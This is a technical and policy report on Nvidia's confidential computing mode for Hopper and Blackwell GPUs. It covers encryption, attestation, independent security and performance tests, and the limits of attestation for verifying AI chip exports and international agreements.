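Descriptions of CC mode conflict on whether data stays encrypted while the GPU processes it. Supermicro promises in *Secure AI*, a marketing page for its servers with Blackwell GPUs, that code and data "remain encrypted during computation". Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential computing software, writes that everything runs in plaintext inside the H100 once the data has arrived.

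In its 2023 developer post on the H100, a Hopper GPU, Nvidia stated that the compute engines run plaintext code on plaintext data and that the GPU does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, where Nvidia considers it safe from "everyday physical attack tools". An attacker can clip a probe onto the wiring between a CPU and a GPU, but reaching the wiring inside a chip package takes much more skill and equipment.

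The B200 and B300 probably store data in GPU memory as plaintext, as Hopper does, but the evidence is indirect. Nertney and Mandakolathur, whose white paper covers both generations, never state directly whether the GPU encrypts its memory. They mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that sentence would also apply to Hopper, where it can't be literally true, so it is weak evidence that Blackwell encrypts its memory. In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts traffic to those chips. The notes include no such statement for the B200, whose memory is inside the package, which suggests that the B200 doesn't encrypt it.

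On both Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's confidential computing is designed to protect only against basic physical attacks, and Nvidia's white paper puts sophisticated ones out of scope. This limit matters little to a hospital, since a cloud provider is unlikely to cut open a GPU to steal the hospital's scans. But a government may have to consider an owner who has a laboratory and months to work on the chip.

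### Off, on and developer tools

CC mode has three settings. The default is "off", in which the GPU works normally without these protections. The "on" setting applies all of them. The developer tools setting lets programmers measure their software's performance while its data takes the same encrypted route as in the "on" setting.

Nvidia has described the developer tools setting inconsistently. Its 2023 post calls the setting a partial mode with "security protections disabled". Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption stays on and only the performance counters become accessible. Nvidia likewise writes, on the page for the tool that manages these settings, that the security features stay enabled except for the blocks against debugging and performance measurement. Perhaps "security protections" in the 2023 post referred only to those blocks. The difference matters little to a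 verifier, because a GPU with this setting fails attestation.

The "on" setting disables all of the GPU's performance counters, so nobody can read them, including the tenant. These circuits count events inside the chip, such as memory accesses. Programmers use them to find out why a program is slow, and someone else could use them to infer what the program is doing. Disabling them helps the hospital, but an inspector who wanted to tell training from ordinary use would lose a source of evidence. An owner who switches to the developer tools setting to make the counters readable can no longer pass the check.

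Only someone with control of the host can turn CC mode on or off. Nertney writes in *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (2023) that switching an H100 into or out of CC mode takes a privileged command from the host, and his 2026 guide repeats this for both Hopper and Blackwell. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a second route through the server's management controller. On either route, the command writes the new setting to a memory chip on the GPU board, and the setting takes effect when the host resets the GPU. During the reset, the firmware erases the GPU's memory and session keys, puts up the firewalls if the new setting requires them, and only then lets the host communicate with the GPU again.

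The tenant of a rented GPU cannot change the confidential computing setting but can see in the attestation report which of the three modes is active. Similarly, a regulator can ask the owner for a report showing that confidential computing is on but cannot turn it on remotely. Nertney's instructions describe no way for outsiders to lock the setting.

Suppose the operator in Kuala Lumpur sends the export official a valid report at noon. Five minutes later, the operator could turn CC mode off, reset the H100 and use it for anything. The official would not find out until the next check, and there may not be one.

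Software with an open session on the GPU would detect a change to the setting sooner, because the setting can't change without a reset, and a reset destroys the session keys. Nvidia (2025) says in an operations guide that the keys also disappear if the driver exits, and that the GPU then won't accept a new session until the next reset. As long as the session continues, the tenant knows that the mode is still on. The official doesn't have a session unless the owner agrees to run her software inside the virtual machine.

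Nvidia also supplies software for managing the setting across many servers. Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes a default for a whole cluster managed with Kubernetes and exceptions for individual servers. The administrator must make sure no jobs are running before changing the setting, because the software resets the GPUs without first clearing jobs from them.

### One GPU at a time

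Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, but tenants could not use CC mode until July 2023, when Nvidia released it for early access with version 12.2 Update 1 of CUDA, its software platform for GPU programs. Nertney advised developers to use the early releases only with representative code and data (sample scans rather than a hospital's real ones, for example), because the releases might not yet do everything he described.

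Nvidia made confidential computing mode generally available in early 2024. Nertney's guides date their general-release version to February. *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell, 2024), an analyst's note dated April 30, reports that the release happened that week. Nvidia may have finished the documentation two months before the announcement.

At that point, each confidential virtual machine could have only one GPU. Blackwell later had the same limit. The August 2025 release notes list single-GPU mode on the B200 as generally available, with the same staging buffer as on Hopper. The same release let an operator run several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. For confidential containers, by contrast, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* requires the operator to put every GPU in the server into CC mode and assign them all to one virtual machine.

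A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for the largest models, so developers split these models across several GPUs. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, and CC mode has to protect that traffic as well.

### Eight GPUs on Hopper

Nvidia originally planned to encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs on Hopper. In their 2023 talk, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how one GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and sends it over NVLink to a staging buffer in the other GPU's unprotected memory. The receiving GPU's copy engine then decrypts the data into its protected region. Both GPUs hold the same session key.

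Nvidia instead released Protected PCIe, a mode in which one confidential virtual machine gets all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Data between the CPU and the GPUs still passes through an encrypted staging buffer, but data between GPUs travels over NVLink in plaintext. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode became generally available with CUDA 12.8, and Nertney's guide added multi-GPU instructions in February 2025.

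A tenant in Protected PCIe mode has to trust the switches, since plaintext passes through them. Nvidia therefore gives the tenant exclusive use of all four and includes them in attestation. The wiring between the GPUs and the switches has no such safeguard, and someone who tapped it could read the data. The mode works only on air-cooled eight-GPU Hopper servers. The virtual machine has to take all eight GPUs, so a tenant who needs only two has to rent the whole server or do without the protection.

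### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The switches carry only ciphertext, so the tenant no longer has to trust them, and Blackwell does not need Protected PCIe.

The chips contained the necessary circuits well before anyone could use them. The August 2025 edition of Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper lists up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine, with encrypted NVLink, among the modes that Nvidia "currently supports". But Nvidia's release notes from the same month, which are the better guide to what customers could run, still give a limit of one GPU per virtual machine and describe it as temporary.

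A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, supports this. One user set up a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, but NVLink did not appear. The reply was that an upcoming release would enable it on the B200. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. Nertney's guide added Blackwell in January 2026, and its April edition lists the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU modes. By mid-2026, Nvidia had published speed tests of CC mode on the B300 and described encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs on both chips.

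### Direct encrypted transfers

Blackwell's hardware can also work without the staging buffer between the CPU and the GPU because it supports two standards, TDISP and IDE. Under TDISP, the confidential virtual machine accepts the GPU as a trusted device and lets it read and write private memory directly. IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Transfers are faster because the driver no longer has to encrypt each batch and copy it to shared memory. The CPU must also support both standards, and any PCIe switch between the two chips must let the encrypted traffic through.

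Direct transfers may not be in use yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe them in one place as an available alternative and in another as something for "the future". The August 2025 release notes mention only staging buffers, and *Supported Platforms* does not list direct transfers. In its mid-2026 post on the B300, Nvidia still says that CC mode reduces bandwidth between the CPU and the GPU.

The table gives the dates on which software made each feature usable:

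| Feature | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU per virtual machine | Early access July 2023, general release early 2024 | B200: general release by August 2025 |
| Eight GPUs, plaintext NVLink (Protected PCIe) | February 2025 | Not needed |
| Up to eight GPUs, encrypted NVLink | Planned in 2023, never released | B200: around January 2026; B300: by mid-2026 |
| Direct encrypted transfers | No hardware support | Hardware support, no confirmed release |
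| Encryption of GPU memory | No | RTX PRO 6000: yes, August 2025; B200 and B300: probably not |

For both generations, Nvidia released an important part of CC mode about two years after announcing the chip. An H100 sold in 2022 could gain the mode later only if its owner installed the new firmware and drivers. To know what an exported chip can do, a regulator therefore needs its software versions as well as its model number.

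Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a plan for several tenants to share one H100, each with a protected slice of the chip, but Nvidia's 2025 operations guide lists the partitioning feature as unsupported in CC mode.

The same guide rules out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Large training runs use it to move data between servers without involving the CPU. In CC mode, the firewall around the protected region blocks this direct access, so data for another server presumably has to pass through the staging buffer and the virtual machine first. That could slow a training run spread over hundreds of servers, and encrypted NVLink does not help beyond the eight GPUs in one machine.

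## What independent tests found about security and cost

Most of the public information about CC mode comes from Nvidia, which promises that a machine's operator cannot read a tenant's data and that the GPU barely slows down. Outside researchers have tested both claims. More of them have measured speed, which anyone can do on a rented GPU, than have tested security, which requires working around closed firmware.

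### Inside a running H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State, who traced the H100's start-up and certificates, also studied how data moves once the GPU is running. They used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one of the GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. Because they controlled both the host and the virtual machine, they could compare what the tenant's software sent with what the operator could see.

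Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, which runs inside the operating system. The researchers added logging to this code and to a related driver that manages memory. They could not do the same for the GPU's firmware or for the CUDA user-mode driver, the library that connects a tenant's program to the GPU, because both are closed-source. Instead, they watched the messages going in and out of these two components.

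In one experiment, researchers tested the barrier around the GPU's control registers by writing a program that simulates a hostile operator. The program reads the whole 16-megabyte window through which the host accesses these registers, four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |
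| Any other value | 7.94% | 0.02% |

A zero can mean that CC mode is hiding a register or that nothing exists at that address, so the 99.78% figure overstates how much the mode hides. The last row is more informative, because about 333,000 fields returned a value with CC mode off and only 1,042 did with it on. That 99.7% drop is consistent with Nvidia's statement that the host loses access to over 99% of the registers.

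The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but Nvidia has not published what the 1,042 fields do. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which settings an operator could still change.

### Six routes between the CPU and the GPU

The researchers also traced data along six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. All six use memory that the operator can read, but their protections differ.

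| Route | Protection | Exposed to the operator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP, and its replies | Encrypted contents | Labels and queue positions | Reveals activity; possible interference with the order of commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Time taken | No direct leak; timing may reveal size |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A counter that changes with each fault | Low risk |
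| Unified memory (one address space for CPU and GPU) | Encryption for most data, signatures for set-up commands | Queue data and status signals of the set-up channel | Some leakage; signatures limit interference |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands and their completion signals | Reveals erasures; possible false completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Probably encrypted | Unknown | None, because the software is closed |

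The most serious exposure was in the management commands, which Gu and colleagues decoded using a list of 1,588 command types. Nvidia encrypts the contents of each command but leaves some of the surrounding labels in plaintext. An operator can use these labels to follow the GPU's activity and sometimes to infer the type of command. The operator might also be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but could not alter their contents without detection.

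The researchers timed all 4,394 memory transfers that took place during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so an operator could learn something about the size of encrypted data by timing the transfers.

The SEC2 processor erases memory in CC mode. It cannot encrypt, so it sends a plaintext message when it finishes, which an operator could tamper with. Gu and colleagues do not know why Nvidia designed SEC2 this way.

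The researchers conclude that Nvidia protects most bulk data and commands but leaves some metadata, timing and coordination signals exposed. They recommend encrypting the metadata and making the timing less revealing, and they reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team before publishing. The paper does not describe anyone recovering a tenant's data.

However, a tenant's most valuable data takes the CUDA route, and the researchers could not confirm whether that route is secure. In the earlier example of a hospital renting an H100, both the chest scans and the diagnostic model would go this way. The researchers saw the CUDA driver fetch encryption keys and reasoned that it must use them to protect the data, but they could not follow the data itself.

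The exposed signals reveal the GPU's activity to its operator. This matters less to a regulator than to a tenant, because the operator is often the party under inspection. An inspector with access to the host might find the signals useful, but Gu and colleagues did not test whether they could distinguish training from ordinary use.

The researchers tested only single H100s, because their server did not support CC mode across several GPUs. They based their discussion of Blackwell and multi-GPU modes on driver code and documents alone. Some of the findings may still apply to Blackwell, which still used the same kind of staging buffer as Hopper in driver version 590. Others may already be out of date for both generations, since the tests used driver versions 550 and 570. Nvidia had already changed the keys for erasing memory between driver versions.

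CC mode also depends on the CPU, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections that AMD and Intel processors provide for confidential virtual machines.

### Speed tests on Hopper

Most of the speed tests measure how fast a language model answers queries, usually as throughput, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the GPU produces per second. The percentages below are the throughput lost by turning CC mode on.

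Early tests found that confidential computing reduced performance only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three models on an H100 and an H200 and found losses below 9%. Several of these researchers work for Phala, which develops confidential computing software. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) found similar losses on an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. The loss shrank as they gave the GPU longer inputs and more requests at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200.

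Two other studies found much larger losses. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran three models in turn on one H100, repeatedly unloading one to load another. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) sent a steady stream of requests to an H100 rented from Google's cloud.

| Study | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
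|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 8.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 70B, one request at a time | None measurable |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, various input lengths and batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, taking turns | 31–41% |
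| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral 7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% |

Some of these figures differ from the published ones because the studies divide by the slower speed, with CC mode on. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% this way, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45–70% higher with the mode off. If a GPU handles 100 requests with CC mode on and 170 with it off, throughput is 70% higher with the mode off, but turning it on reduces throughput by 70 out of 170, or 41%.

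The result for the 70-billion-parameter model looks better than it is because the H100 produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, with or without CC mode. At that speed, a delay of a few milliseconds makes no visible difference.

### Speed tests on Blackwell

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most thorough measurements of the current generation. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200s and Intel processors. They used the same GPUs and disks for both halves of each comparison and restarted the system between runs. Restarting mattered because an early, less controlled run had shown a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually loses 2%.

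Yin and Wang (2026) tested the B300 for Phala and reported the results in *The Serialized Bridge*. They had the machine for a limited time and ran most tests only once, so their results are better evidence for large effects than for small ones. Nvidia has also published a B300 benchmark.

| Study | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
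| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 12% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light load | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 13–26% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 28% |
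| Nvidia | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |

In Nvidia's benchmark, CC mode reduced performance by 3.9% on average, and only two of the 14 settings lost 2% or less, although Nvidia's headline figure is 98% of normal performance. Phala and Confidential.ai also have a commercial interest in reporting small losses, which makes the large losses they published for standard software more credible.

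### Why the results differ

CC mode slows computation inside the GPU by almost nothing. In Yin and Wang's test of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, the B300 lost only 0.2% of its speed. Data transfer from the CPU to the GPU slowed much more, with the sustained rate falling from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The slowdown from CC mode therefore depends mainly on how often a workload moves data between the two chips, and how much it moves.

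Yin and Wang attribute the small loss of speed inside the GPU to the firewall around its memory, which protects data without encrypting it. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, another Blackwell chip, does encrypt its memory, but they tested only Hopper. The speed tests don't show whether Blackwell chips encrypt their memory, because a test that mainly accessed the B300's own memory ran 9% slower.

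Even a tiny message across the link takes longer in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid found that each time the CPU submits work to a B200, it takes about 12 microseconds longer than normal. To produce the next token for every request in a batch, the software may submit work many times. If it does so n times, and the whole step normally takes T, then

share of throughput lost = (n × 12 µs) / (T + n × 12 µs)

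In one test, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, submitted work about 185 times per step. That adds 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, a 33% loss of throughput, which matches the measured result. With a larger model or batch, a step might take 22 milliseconds, and the same delay would reduce throughput by only 9%. Programmers can also reduce the delay by bundling submissions. In a simplified test program, bundling everything into one submission reduced the extra time per step from 141% to 4%.

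This probably also explains why Wang and colleagues found a larger loss for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for Mistral 7B, even though Zhu and colleagues had found that larger models lose less. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It therefore does less computation per token than Mistral 7B, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time per token.

The 34–39% loss with standard software has a related cause. Normally, the software copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In CC mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid's patch gives the copying to a separate worker so the rest of the program can continue. Yin and Wang recovered part of the loss by changing one vLLM setting. In their test, the B300 produced 4,522 tokens per second with CC mode off and 3,550 with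 it on. The new setting raised the CC-mode figure to 4,104, cutting the loss from 21% to 9%.

Faster GPUs tend to lose a larger share of their performance. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finishes its computation sooner, but the delays on the link stay about the same, so they take up a larger share of the total time. The loss on a newer chip may therefore be larger than the loss measured on an H100.

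The losses in Martínez Ibarra and colleagues' study came from loading models. Once a model was in GPU memory, it ran equally fast in both modes. Yin and Wang used better software to cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a B300 in CC mode from 287 seconds to 8.

When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them adds to the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between B200s by 11% to 18%. The effect on a whole workload depends on how much the GPUs communicate. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss from encryption to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. The loss was also smaller for longer answers, falling from 14% at 256 tokens to about 1% at 2,048, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing a query and the delay is less noticeable while they generate the answer.

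Training requires constant communication between GPUs. On eight B200s, one training step took 15.8 seconds with CC mode on and 13.95 seconds with it off, a 12% reduction in the training done in a given time. With FP8, a lower-precision number format, the reduction was 19%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs and expect no software fix.

### What a permanent requirement would cost

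Suppose a government required CC mode on every GPU at all times, and an operator has 1,000 servers with eight B200s each. Half the servers answer queries with well-tuned software and lose 3% of their output. The other half train models, each server working on its own model, and lose 11.7%. The total loss is

500 × 0.03 + 500 × 0.117 = 15 + 58.5 ≈ 74 servers

Under the requirement, the operator would lose about as much output as 74 servers normally produce, or 7% of the fleet. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPUs draw no more power in CC mode, so the electricity bill would not go up. The mode also reserves about 0.7 of the more than 180 gigabytes of memory on each B200.

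An operator that uses standard software, generates short answers or changes models often would lose more. The estimate also leaves out the time to start confidential virtual machines and run attestation, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and does not slow individual queries, but a regulator might want more frequent checks.

The performance loss is hardest to estimate for the largest training runs, because they spread one model over many servers and CC mode prevents direct transfers between a GPU and the network. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which this limited traffic between confidential H100 machines to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 normally. Asad and Grunseid did not test training across servers on Blackwell. For the very large models that an international agreement would probably target, 12% is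 therefore more likely to be the minimum loss than the typical one.

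## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

A government that accepted the drawbacks of permanent CC mode would get regular attestation reports. Each report would prove a few facts about a chip, mostly those a tenant needs to know. These limits follow from Nvidia's threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks that the design should withstand.

### The attacks Nvidia planned for

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack that CC mode should withstand: software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the encryption, rollback to older software, and replay of old data. They exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks.

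Gu and colleagues describe the attacker in more detail, as someone who may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware. The attacker may also load different firmware onto the GPU's board, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, or pull it out of the server. But the design is not guaranteed to stop someone who opens the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

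Nvidia aims to stop a device on the CPU's memory wiring from leaking data, but it leaves the protection of that memory to the CPU's manufacturer. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) reports that neither Intel nor AMD claims to protect against devices that actively interfere with the wiring, and that researchers have carried out such attacks for under $1,000. Some recent physical attacks extracted the keys that sign attestations for SGX, an older Intel technology, and they also affect TDX, its successor for virtual machines. These attacks could undermine the CPU's report on the virtual machine, but they would not let an attacker forge the GPU's report, which the GPU signs with its own key.

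These exclusions suit a tenant, who notices an outage at once and can move to another provider.

### When the chip's owner is the suspect

A regulator, unlike a tenant, typically controls nothing on the machine. If a company uses its own GPUs, it is both the operator and the tenant.

Such a company controls the confidential virtual machine, which the design has to trust. Gu and colleagues point out that this virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who takes it over undermines the GPU's protections. The company can log in to it without having to break in, as an outside attacker would. Many published attacks on Nvidia GPUs also assume that the attacker has direct access to the GPU, as this owner does. That access isn't enough to forge a report, because the signing key stays inside the chip, but it gives the owner more ways to attempt an attack than the operator of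 a rented machine would have.

An owner trying to extract a chip's device identity key could break some chips and try again on others, whereas a spy who opens a chip to read a tenant's data fails if that chip breaks. At the price of $30,000 per H100 used in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), ruining ten would cost $300,000, or 0.1% of the price of a 10,000-GPU fleet. It isn't clear that anyone could extract the key this way, and a stolen key could be used to impersonate only one chip, until Nvidia found out and revoked it.

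Denial of service is a much easier way to evade a regulator. An owner can avoid sending reports by switching off the GPU, the network or the software that collects them.

### What a report supports, claim by claim

The table covers the case where the report is valid and contains the verifier's own one-time number, nobody has extracted the chip's keys, and the verifier trusts Nvidia's root key. A rival state may not trust that key.

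| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU | Yes | Its certificates lead to Nvidia's root, and the signature requires a key from inside the chip |
| It runs approved firmware | Yes | The measurements match Nvidia's manifests |
| It is in the stated mode | Yes, when it signs | The measurements cover settings, but the owner can change the mode afterwards |
| It is in a particular place | No | The report contains no location, and anyone can forward it |
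| It belongs to a particular company | No | The certificate identifies the chip, and a sale does not change the certificate |
| A particular customer is using it | No | Users log in to the virtual machine, and the GPU does not measure their accounts |
| It runs a particular program | No | The GPU measures its own firmware and settings, not the tenant's program |
| It has done a certain amount of computation | No | The report contains no count of operations or hours |
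| It did nothing forbidden last month | No | The report covers the chip's current state, and a reset erases its memory |
| The owner has no other chips | No | Each report covers one GPU |

A valid attestation doesn't prove that a Blackwell GPU is in CC mode, because the GPU can also pass in ordinary mode. Nvidia's list of the results in an NRAS token has no field for CC mode. On Hopper, a pass is good evidence that either CC mode or the related Protected PCIe mode is on, because Nvidia documents attestation only for those two modes. A regulator who needs to know the mode would probably have to examine the measurement records as well as the overall result.

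A valid attestation doesn't prove where the chip is. If an export official in Washington sends a one-time number to an operator in Kuala Lumpur, the operator could forward it to an H100 in another country and return that chip's report. The signature, the number and the measurements would all be correct. If the operator had bought that H100 lawfully and then smuggled it out, the device identity would also match the sales records.

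*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek et al., 2025) describes the same weakness in the attestation of confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors. It matters to tenants too, because these processors are not designed to resist some physical attacks, so tenants have to trust the place where the machine stands. The paper proposes tying the CPU's report to a second signed report from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, and Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google's cloud with Intel processors. Their scheme treats the cloud provider as a neutral party that would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. That may be reasonable for a bank's customers who want to know that the bank's software really runs in Google's data center, but it would not help a regulator who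 suspects the data center's owner. Timing a chip's responses can also narrow down its location, but this requires a separate measurement.

The CPU's attestation comes closer than the GPU's to identifying the program being run. Intel describes GPU-only attestation as incomplete for confidential computing and prefers a combined check of both chips. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) defines a common format for combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Rezabek and colleagues, Intel's TDX can measure the virtual machine's firmware, operating system and applications, while AMD's SEV-SNP measures only what is present at launch.

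With a combined report and a list of approved software, a regulator could learn that the virtual machine had loaded an unmodified copy of a standard training program. But the same program can train a small medical model or a very large forbidden one, depending on the data and settings the user supplies later.

A valid attestation does not prove how much computation a GPU has done or how it was used in the past. An H100 that sits idle all month and one that trains a model day and night can produce the same measurements. CC mode also disables the performance counters, which might have shown the difference. Recording the encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU would not help much either, because the session keys would normally be gone by the time an inspector asked for them a month later.

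Attestation reports can prove a minimum number of chips but not a maximum. If 1,000 different GPUs sign fresh numbers, the owner has access to at least 1,000 GPUs, but may have 1,400. Nvidia's list includes one optional field about a GPU's connections to NVLink switches, which might help to map a single server but would reveal nothing about other servers.

### Hiding work from the operator and the inspector

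CC mode limits what an operator can tell an inspector. An inspector might ask a cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur what a customer did with 500 GPUs. If the customer used an ordinary virtual machine, the provider could have examined the memory while the job was running, or let the inspector do it. With CC mode on, the provider could hand over the customer's name, bills and power readings, but would know little else.

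Requiring regular attestation reports from Hopper H100s would conflict with inspecting their workloads, because owners would have to turn on CC mode, which hides the work. Blackwell can attest in ordinary mode, so a regulator could collect reports from a B200 and still send someone to look at the running software. In ordinary mode, however, tenants would lose the protection from the provider that CC mode gives them, and some could not lawfully or safely do without it.

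A company that runs its own work on its own GPUs can't claim not to know what they are doing, since it controls the virtual machine and can see everything in it. CC mode makes little difference here, because the company could hide its work just as well by refusing to let an inspector in.

Supporters of reuse argue that the same isolation can protect an inspection. Baker and colleagues describe a test in which the owner supplies a model and the inspector supplies the test questions. Both sides review and approve the test program before it runs under confidential computing, so the owner can't see the questions and the inspector can't copy the model. The program outputs a signed result, which can be just "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

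Such a test would probably be the best use of CC mode for a regulator, but it covers only the model that the owner hands over. The owner could train a different model on the same chips without disclosing it. Baker and colleagues therefore want chips to sign a certificate for each job. They call a certificate authentic if the chip really signed it, and a set of certificates comprehensive only if the owner can't delete one or avoid creating one.

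Comprehensive certificates would require firmware that records every job and a secure boot that the owner can't turn off or bypass. Nvidia's secure boot already refuses unsigned firmware, but Nvidia's documentation doesn't describe firmware that keeps such a record. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are strong enough, partly because determined researchers have often broken similar features elsewhere.

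### What silence means

Nvidia does not require anyone to send reports. It describes its monitoring service as opt-in and installed by the customer, and says its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

A chip that never reports may be in another country with a new owner, but it may also be switched off, broken or in a warehouse. Or it may be working as Nvidia intended, either in a data center with no internet connection, for which Nvidia offers local verification, or as an H100 in ordinary mode, which has no documented way to attest.

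How strongly a chip's failure to report suggests smuggling depends on how many lawful chips also fail to report. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has imported 10,000 GPUs and smugglers have since taken 200 of them, none of which report.

| | Voluntary reporting | Compulsory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lawful chips that report | 10% | 99% |
| Silent lawful chips | 8,820 | 98 |
| Silent smuggled chips | 200 | 200 |
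| Chance that a silent chip is smuggled | 2.2% | 67% |

Both columns assume the same technology. When reporting is voluntary, a chip that doesn't report is hardly more likely to have been smuggled than one picked at random, which has a 2% chance. When reporting is compulsory, failure to report is a good reason to investigate, although a third of the chips that don't report were not smuggled.

### Making silence a breach

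Supporters of reuse can therefore reply that a law or contract could supply what the chip lacks. Baker and colleagues note that a party's refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also make refusal a breach. They suggest similarly treating a cloud provider's or host government's failure to report a violation as a possible sign of complicity, since either may be able to detect violations sooner than an international inspector.

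A sales contract could work in much the same way. The seller could refuse to deliver more GPUs, spare parts or support to a customer whose existing GPUs stop reporting. This would give customers who want to buy more GPUs later a reason to keep their existing ones reporting.

The other half of the reply is that any further check needs proof of identity. A location check is of little use unless the verifier knows which chip is responding. The same goes for an audit. An auditor with a list of 10,000 device identities can pick 150 at random and require the owner to produce each of them. If 2% of the chips are missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

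1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

A fresh signature from each chip is much harder to fake than a printed serial number, whose label an owner could move from one board to another. This holds only if the auditor can rule out that the owner forwarded the signing request to a chip elsewhere.

The auditor also shouldn't give the owner time to prepare. For this reason, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits should be random or at very short notice. The version of this US bill on chip smuggling that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable method.

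The Senate text of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, requires companies with an export license to report promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or with the wrong user. This duty falls on the exporter, not the foreign owner. Under this wording, a chip that merely stops sending reports may not trigger it.

An amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sets a broader requirement, that exported chips have a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. Nvidia's attestation report could not meet that requirement alone, since it contains no location. A chip that stopped reporting would also keep working, and the consequences would be purely legal. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring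 a kill switch or geofencing.

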